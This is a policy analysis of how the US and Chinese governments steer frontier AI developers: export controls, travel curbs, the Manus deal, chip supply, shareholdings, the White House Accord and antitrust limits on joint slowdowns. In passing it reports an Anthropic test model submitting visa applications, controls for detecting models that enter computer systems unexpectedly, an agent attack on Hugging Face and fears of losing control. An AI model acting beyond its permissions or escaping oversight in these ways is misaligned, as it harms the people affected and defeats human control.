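Beijing can also steer companies without a binding rule. In October it proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by late November, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker hacking abilities, and Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen without the weights. The timing suggests that the companies were responding to the government, but they had other reasons as well. CrowdStrike, a security company, had just found that hackers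 used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, and American developers were already restricting the models that were best at hacking.

Investor pressure is somewhat weaker than in the United States, because the state has shown that it will overrule shareholders. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, from raising more than $34 billion in a share sale, two days before trading was due to start. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders to satisfy in its early years. But Zhipu and MiniMax now have public investors who expect growth. A developer that paused would also lose customers to half a dozen Chinese competitors, and the state would find it harder to remove that competition than to overrule shareholders.

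### Researchers who need permission to travel

In March 2025 the Chinese authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear that they would leak data or accept job offers (The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). By May 2026 founders, researchers and executives at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for foreign trips, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China has long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies. The new limits also covered private employees whom officials had listed as important to the country.

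In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips abroad. A researcher whose family stays in China is much less likely to take a job abroad.

All of this comes from unnamed sources. The ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May, and nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list. But several rounds of reporting describe the same policy becoming stricter, and the Manus case is consistent with that.

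Mobile researchers are therefore a much smaller problem for China's government than for the US government if the aim is to keep knowledge in the country. The controls do less, however, to keep a team together. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, announced in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi. Chinese law lets employers bind senior and specialist staff to paid non-competes for up to two years, whereas California bans nearly all of them, but Chinese companies still recruit from one another.

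Travel limits also give engineers a new reason to leave. As Bloomberg pointed out, an engineer who wants an international career may decide to go abroad before becoming important enough for the list. Chinese researchers already abroad may hesitate to return. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI, and others might hesitate to follow him if the job meant giving up the freedom to travel. The policy could therefore protect secrets now but make recruiting harder later, though it is too recent for anyone to have measured this.

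### How the Manus review ended

Manus makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research. The agent relies on other companies' models, so Manus is not a frontier developer. Its Chinese founders moved its headquarters to Singapore, cut most of its staff in China and closed the Chinese service. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy the company for about $2 billion.

China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus on 27 April 2026 and ordered the parties to withdraw. Its public statement was one line long and did not name Meta (ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). By then Meta had already paid and Manus's staff had joined it, according to Quartz (2026), so the companies had to undo a completed deal.

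The legal basis was China's 2021 rules on foreign investments that affect national security. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign AI acquisition under those rules. The order did not explain the decision, so Zhou infers that the reasons were technology developed in China, data connected with China, and an apparent attempt to escape Chinese regulation by moving. On his reading, officials looked at where the technology and the people came from and gave little weight to the company's address.

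The authorities also reportedly stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. That may explain why a company based in Singapore and a buyer based in California both obeyed.

The separation took about four months. Meta cut off Manus's access to its internal data in June, and Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. Its founders and investors bought the company back, as Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) reports. On 8 October its parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and earlier backers such as Tencent. Press reports put its value at $4 billion, twice what Meta paid, but the company has not confirmed this. The two co-founders had meanwhile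 appeared at a product launch in Singapore, so any travel ban on them had ended or allowed exceptions (Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*).

Beijing got most of what it wanted. Meta, an American company, lost the technology and the team, and Manus is hiring in China again. But Manus still has its headquarters in Singapore, and the state acted only after the founders had moved away and sold the company. Meta also keeps anything useful its engineers learned in the months they worked with Manus.

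The legal power resembles that of the American investment committee, CFIUS, but China can go further to enforce a decision and refuses foreign money more readily. Around the time of the Manus order, officials told Moonshot and StepFun to turn down American investment unless they had clearance, and ByteDance faces similar limits, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Quartz. Foreign capital is therefore a weaker obstacle to coordination in China. Foreign customers still matter, since Chinese developers increasingly look for sales abroad, and foreign data centres matter a great deal.

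### Chips that Beijing can't order

Dependence on suppliers is the only obstacle that is clearly greater in China. The American government can negotiate with Nvidia and Amazon at home, but Chinese developers want chips that an American company designs and a Taiwanese one makes, and the American government has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Many Chinese developers responded by renting computers abroad, especially in South-East Asia.

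A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators already providing such a service need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was late and might not appear until 2027. One source said the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company lost all its foreign computing power. Zhipu's delay can't be entirely due to the rule, which was only a week old when Reuters reported the delay.

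Beijing has made the chip shortage worse in the short run. In spring 2026 Trump said it had mostly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Trump is not a neutral source, but his remark fits other evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems had forced the company to return to Nvidia's and delayed the model's release.

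The policy has helped Chinese chip makers, who now have 41% of the domestic market for AI chips by one industry estimate. These sales don't show that the chips can train a frontier model, because the state can make a company buy Huawei's processors even if they aren't reliable enough for a long training run. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether the processors are that reliable. If they are, China's developers will depend less on foreign suppliers than America's do, since even Nvidia relies on Taiwan.

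### Many laboratories and competing provinces

Chinese AI companies duplicate a lot of work, which a central programme would avoid. At least eight of them train large general models, and they use different hardware. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, according to Triolo, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have adapted their software to Huawei's chips. If the Chinese government tried to pool the country's computing power, it would face the same problem of incompatible chips as the US government would, but with fewer good chips and some of them in other countries.

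Local governments add to the duplication, because officials compete to attract industries of the future. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The central government had encouraged the construction of data centres, but that month Reuters reported that many new ones were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity and that Beijing was planning a national network to sell the rest. China was therefore short of advanced chips even while badly placed ones sat idle.

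Competition between developers also has advantages. If Beijing had picked one national champion in 2022, it would probably have chosen Baidu or another established company, and DeepSeek might never have got the chips to build the models that surprised many people in 2025. A central programme would have wasted less money but could have backed the wrong method.

### Models that nobody can recall

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Beijing can order a Chinese website to delete them, and Washington could put pressure on Hugging Face, the American company through which many people download models, but neither government can delete the copies that companies, universities and criminals already have.

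The size of these models limits who can use them. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up two terabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips to fit in memory. This requirement excludes most individuals, but few large companies and no governments.

China's leaders have not settled how open they want the country's AI models to be. In a speech in July 2026, Xi called for both open-source development and "security and controllability". Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the state insists on both aims even when they conflict, and that observers who heard only the call for openness were mistaken. Also in July, officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the best models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing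 is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

The resulting draft, published on 16 October, would require an export licence for the weights, source code and architecture of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities. The American rule on model weights that the Trump administration abandoned used the same 10^26 threshold. Like that rule, the draft exempts technology that is already public. It also leaves foreigners free to use a Chinese model over the internet, according to the law firm Akin in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

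Companies must already register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October, according to an account linked to state television (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). The licence requirement was still a proposal on 3 December (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026)). It is unclear how the exemption would treat a model that has not yet been published. The control is weak if publication itself makes a model exempt, but if officials can refuse the first release, they have the most important power, because nobody can stop a model from spreading after that.

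Open models trail the best closed ones by several months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* collected the latest figures in November 2026:

- Mozilla estimated in September that open models were three to six months behind.
- Epoch AI put Zhipu's open GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its broader estimate for the best open models had been about four months.
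- On Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark results, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. The index had recently changed its method, and its points don't convert into months.

The same article suggested that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose foreign computing power and access to American models' answers, though nobody has measured a gap of that size. Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship model's weights could widen the gap for open models even if Chinese developers keep up.

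The gap is roughly how long a state programme in either country could keep an ability to itself before others could download something similar. Half a year might be decisive in a war, or if AI had begun to speed up its own development. In ordinary competition, a lead that short is a small benefit for withholding a model that customers would have paid for.

### Whether China has a state AGI programme

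The American argument for a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes that China is trying to get there first. Analysts who study Chinese policy closely disagree about whether it is, partly because they define "programme" differently.

Those who think China's government is trying to build AGI can point to official texts and state funding. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Qian, quotes a policy text that tells officials to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". In 2020 the Beijing city government helped set up an institute with general AI in its name. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan’s AI Development*, found that leading state-funded institutes were pursuing routes to AGI other than large language models, including AI that learns through contact with the physical world. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central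 to Beijing’s AI Strategy* goes further, arguing that the Party now treats general intelligence as attainable and necessary, and combines its pursuit with spreading AI through the economy. It cites a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AGI is "a certainty", which is good evidence of Alibaba's ambition but much weaker evidence of the government's.

The sceptics look at what the state measures and funds. Its 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which it could do without AGI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI devices and agents among people and companies by 2027, and 90% by 2030. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in UBTECH to put the robot maker's machines in local car factories. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes that the race is mostly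 an American story, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that China is in several contests, though Americans see only one. American Affairs warns against assuming that China emphasises applications only because it can't reach the frontier.

Much of this evidence is compatible. China pays for some AGI research and its leading companies say they want AGI, while most of the government's published targets concern the use of AI. The state-funded institutes are a small state programme. Nobody has documented a programme that commands the leading developers, with a common budget or a shared laboratory. A secret one is possible, but it would need many of the advanced chips that Zhipu and Moonshot are struggling to rent.

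Chip policy is the best evidence of how urgently Beijing is pursuing AGI. Beijing apparently told its developers to wait for Huawei's chips instead of buying as many H200s as they could get. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the first country to build it would win, would presumably have let them buy the H200s. Waiting makes sense for a government preparing for a long contest in which supplies might be cut off.

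## Coordination without a single national project

If China has no state programme directing its leading developers, the US government has less reason to rush to create its own, and can try to get what it needs from American developers while they stay private. So far it has used research partnerships, early access to new models and a voluntary safety pledge. These have given officials more information and more contact with the companies, but no general power to decide what a developer trains next. President Trump has also talked about taking shares in the companies.

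### The soft-nationalization thesis

Soft nationalization, the idea that the US government would take control of AI gradually, took shape in 2024, partly in response to Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single government project. Its supporters thought a full takeover unlikely because the industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people. They expected policymakers to worry about losing the benefits of competition and to find cheaper ways to deal with national security threats.

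They sketched 13 groups of measures, each ranging from mild to severe. Oversight could start with regular data on a company's operations, move on to inspections and end with officials posted permanently inside the company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts inspectors at reactors. Influence over management could grow from an advisory role to control of the board. The government would use stronger measures as its security worries grew, and would own a company outright only as a last resort. Supporters also predicted that the government would not slow AI development without an international agreement that included rivals such as China.

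The predictions about takeovers and slowdowns have held so far, but the expected escalation has been much less regular. Trump revoked the federal duty to report large training runs, and the June restrictions on Anthropic's customers lasted 18 days. In the June executive order on early access, the government settled for less than it first wanted. The signed version gives it up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners get access, while a rejected May draft allowed up to 90, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had pushed for 14. The process is voluntary, which helps explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the result (Fortune, 2026).

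The thesis is also hard to disprove, because a list that runs from one-off contracts to control of the board will match almost any policy a government adopts. However, supporters of the thesis assumed that officials would push for control and companies would resist, and by the autumn of 2026 the reverse was sometimes true. Amodei was asking for legal limits on how fast his own industry could move, and the president was refusing.

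### Four partial arrangements

The arrangements that Washington has tried or discussed differ most in what happens if a company doesn't cooperate.

| Arrangement | What the state gets | What companies keep | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | AI tools and computers for federal science | Their models, staff and plans | The Energy Department, through contracts |
| Shareholding on the Intel model | A share of the profits | Management and the board | Courts, as with any shareholder agreement |
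| White House Accord | A promise of internal controls and audits | Choice of auditor and of standards | Mainly the companies |
| Super Intelligence Force | Agencies that work together, early warnings | Everything, unless an agency uses its own powers | Each agency separately |

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is much narrower than building AGI. The order directed the Energy Department to link the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories, so that AI models could help researchers in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* that 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met with the energy secretary and other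 officials at the first official meeting in December 2025.

This is a state programme in the ordinary sense, since the government sets the goals and pays, but it doesn't control frontier AI development. Solstice, a machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, will have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, Solstice will have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected the United States to have by the end of 2027.

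The mission matters more because a larger project could grow from it. The national laboratories already have secure buildings, staff with clearances and long experience of classified computing, so a government that decided to build its own frontier laboratory would probably start there. But it would need far more chips, and Congress would have to pay for them.

### Government shareholdings

In August 2025, the US government took a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with money it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. The government got no board seat or special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

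Trump suggested something similar for AI on 5 June 2026, when he told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as "a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had made much the same case days earlier, and that many of Trump's own supporters had turned against the AI companies. Trump returned to the subject in October, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed a 5% stake. At the valuation OpenAI was seeking in November, that stake would be worth $62.5 billion, seven times what the government paid for its share of Intel.

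The main argument for such stakes is that the public should share in the profits, which has little to do with coordination. If the government held shares on the same terms as its Intel stake, it couldn't choose a model's purpose or order a pause. At Anthropic, even a voting stake would give officials little influence, because the founders and the trust hold most of the power. The government also has a weaker bargaining position than it had with Intel, which was losing money and needed the grants, because Anthropic has more cash than it can quickly spend. Officials would have to buy the shares at the market price, persuade the company to give them away, or offer in exchange something only the state can provide, such as a licence or a large contract.

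US Steel is a better model for a government that wants control. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it in June 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" that pays nothing but lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could let the president block the transfer of model weights overseas or the sale of the company to a foreign buyer. This would help to secure the work but do little to direct it, because a veto would not let the president set the developer's plans. Nippon Steel also accepted the share because it needed the government's approval for the purchase, and a developer that is not for sale would not have that reason to accept one.

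Owning shares in an AI developer could make the government a worse regulator. If the Treasury held $60 billion of OpenAI's shares, an official who delayed a model for safety reasons would also reduce the value of a public asset. Putting the shares in an independent fund would lessen this conflict of interest but leave officials with even less influence over the company.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

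Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to iDNES.cz (2026), each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do, creates an internal team to do this, works with independent auditors and forms an independent committee to supervise the teams doing the checking. Amazon and Microsoft, which run many of the data centres that hold the signatories' models, did not sign.

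The companies got deadlines when they met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how its controls will detect models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for these controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

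These dates are useful because outsiders can verify whether a company has hired an auditor, though the auditor's quality is harder to judge. The standards are internal, so two companies could meet the deadline with quite different rules. A board committee is also a weak check at a company whose founder controls the votes and can replace the directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta and Elon Musk can at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

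Audits of company accounts were also voluntary at first, and companies still choose their own auditors. These audits work reasonably well because the law requires them, a regulator inspects the large audit firms, and investors can sue over false statements. The Accord itself has no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, might treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has done with promises about privacy, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force.

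Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

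The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Stan lists the three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord.

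The Force may be most useful for coordinating the government itself. During 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic while other agencies tried out its best model, and a company can't tell what the government wants when agencies act so inconsistently. The Force's members also have strong powers in their own departments over military contracts, foreign investment and competition law. They could use these powers together to pressure a developer, but only within the legal limits Congress set for each.

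According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory body for safety and security standards. He knows this approach from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. FINRA's authority comes from Congress, and most brokers must belong to it to do business. If an AI body without that backing expelled a developer, the developer would carry on as before. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all, since a handful of companies racing for customers and capital created the problem.

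A binding version will probably be up to the Congress elected in November, which convenes on 3 January 2027. Any bill the old Congress has not passed by then will lapse, including the longer renewal of the Defense Production Act and the proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and new committees will consider them. Legislators also lack the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models. In September a coalition asked the White House to publish it, arguing that Congress needs it to write rules into law (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

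### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

A developer can lawfully slow down on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down together may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The penalties include prison for executives, and customers who lose money can claim three times their loss.

Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds as automatically illegal, including a bare agreement between competitors to produce less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could put an agreement to slow AI development in this category, because each company would be promising to develop less than it otherwise would. The law firm thinks even the strongest safety argument would be unlikely to make such an agreement legal.

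An AI developer that defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument that the US Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true. Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and companies could not exempt themselves because they thought competition was unsafe.

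Companies face less legal risk if they jointly fund safety research but decide their own schedules. A law first passed in 1984 requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. But its protection generally doesn't cover an agreement to restrict research outside the venture, and a slowdown would require such an agreement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. In a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight, he suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. Under such an agreement, a model that can break into computer systems by itself might have to pass certain tests before anyone trains it further. Companies might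 also limit the computing power in a training run or the use of AI to improve AI. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) interprets the request as one for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss such limits. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported versions of the proposal within hours.

A promise from the administration not to prosecute would not stop customers, competitors and state attorneys general from bringing antitrust suits. Congress could pass an exemption, and may already have provided one in a part of the Defense Production Act that doesn't expire with the rest. If the president finds that there may be a direct threat to national defence, he can arrange for companies to make voluntary agreements, and those that follow them get a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement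 less harmful to competition would do. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers plan together. Applying it to an AI slowdown would be new, but the text seems to suit a voluntary agreement on dangerous models at least as well as the rest of the act suits a government takeover.

An American exemption would not protect the companies abroad. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for a similar waiver. Since 2004 they have generally had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exception under EU competition law, and they are fined if they judge wrongly.

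Critics think the companies' motive is commercial. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. This criticism has some merit, because an agreement to train less would let every member save money without losing customers to the others. Companies that regularly discuss their training plans could also find it easier to avoid competing on price.

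The suspicion applies less to a law than to a private agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and broader limits on pace. Companies that each obey a law are not conspiring, so they would need no waiver. A speed limit at the frontier would also restrain Anthropic and OpenAI first, giving smaller companies time to catch up. Testing and paperwork would instead favour large companies, which can spread the cost over far more sales.

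### Trump's refusal

Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). According to iDNES.cz, he does not share the fear that people could lose control of AI, and he says its development can't be held back. He also tasked the Super Intelligence Force with keeping America in the lead.

China's reaction to Amodei's essay gave Trump some support, since it offered little reason to expect China to join a slowdown. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the technology in American hands.

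Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But Epoch AI puts China's best open model only about half a year behind Anthropic's best. If American developers took a year longer to reach a given ability and China kept to its present pace, China would get there first. Amodei proposes keeping the export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Chinese progress might also slow if American companies released fewer models for Chinese developers to copy. Neither effect is certain to delay China by six months.

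Trump's position depends on the premise that whoever finishes first will control what they have built. Amodei disputes this, citing the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast is a guess about future models, but the attack did happen, and it makes Trump's confidence harder to defend than it was in the spring.

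### Whether one project would be better

Even if partial arrangements remain weak, a single project might be worse. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares one project with several. Hadshar and Davidson were unsure which would be more secure. Merging Western developers would end the race between them but might intensify the race with China by showing Beijing that the American state was now competing. They gave the most weight to the risk of concentrated power. Several developers limit one another's power because customers and governments can go elsewhere and nobody has exclusive control of the best systems. A single project would remove that limit, so they thought centralizing would probably be bad overall.

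Aschenbrenner gives the best reply, which is that the law restrains a government better than it restrains a chief executive. Competition may also end if automated research lets one company pull far ahead, leaving it with the same power as a state project and fewer legal restraints. Events in 2026 give some support to Hadshar and Davidson. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic, the company could go to court, keep its other customers and publish its side of the argument. Inside a single state project, researchers who objected to a use of their model could do little except resign.

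*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating. It accepts the view of those who favour a race that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power. But that prospect would give a rival that expects to lose a reason to attack before the race ends. Both sides would also cut corners and might lose control of their systems. Even if one side won, its democracy might not survive, because a small group would hold more power than its institutions could restrain.

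They conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, in which each would prefer restraint if it could be confident that the other would also hold back. Invented values for one country's outcomes show how this works:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half, so inspections can change the decision by making each side more confident that the other is holding back. If winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*. That is always more than 4*p*, so greater trust cannot make restraint the better choice. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" fits the second case, while Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on the first. The disagreement is therefore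 mostly about how likely the winner is to lose control of the system, or of its own government.

The best objection to Katzke and Futerman is that an agreement may be harder to verify than they think. They argue that verification is possible because AGI development depends on large numbers of chips, but chip counts have the limits already described, and a country that cheated for a few months might gain the advantage everyone fears. Their argument is also more relevant to the race than to the number of American projects, since a government could in principle merge its developers to slow them all down.

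Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a central project shared by the United States and its allies, who would carry out frontier training runs together in partnership with companies. An international agency would monitor each country's rules, and countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips. Belfield expected an allied project to be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or company, since no partner could easily turn it to its own purposes.

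The plan depends on governments and companies valuing access to chips enough to accept the rules. That seems right for most countries, which have no other source of advanced chips, but less so for the United States, which already has the chips and would be giving up some of its control. In June Washington barred all foreigners, including allies, from Anthropic's best models, which doesn't suggest it is eager to share. Belfield himself thought such institutions might take years or decades to build. They could grow from smaller steps, but Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect the critical period much sooner.

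Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects central control of AI in almost any form. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that governments seeking enough power to prevent every AI disaster could create a danger as serious as the one they feared. He has long preferred to let people experiment and to correct harms as they appear. This assumes that most mistakes with AI will be small enough to correct. The response to the Hugging Face attack fits that assumption fairly well, since the companies found the problem, paused some work and changed their safeguards without a state takeover. Thierer's approach fails if the first serious mistake is too large to reverse. His critics need only show that the chance of such a mistake, even if low, is high enough to justify some control in advance.

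Advocates of outright nationalization argue on democratic grounds that a company that builds AGI would make decisions affecting everyone, and that only a government answers to everyone. They say regulation leaves those decisions with managers and shareholders, whereas public ownership would let voters remove the people in charge and would give the public the profits. Sanders's support for partial ownership comes from similar concerns.

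Nationalizing an AI developer would not by itself make it accountable to voters. The president's appointees would run it, probably in secret, and what they could do with it would depend on whether Congress and the courts could oversee them. The Manhattan Project was publicly owned, yet most members of Congress did not know what they were funding. Congress and the courts could also supervise private companies if Congress passed laws allowing it. Nationalization would still make sense if a developer became too powerful for any regulator to control, but by then the government might find it just as hard to take the company over.
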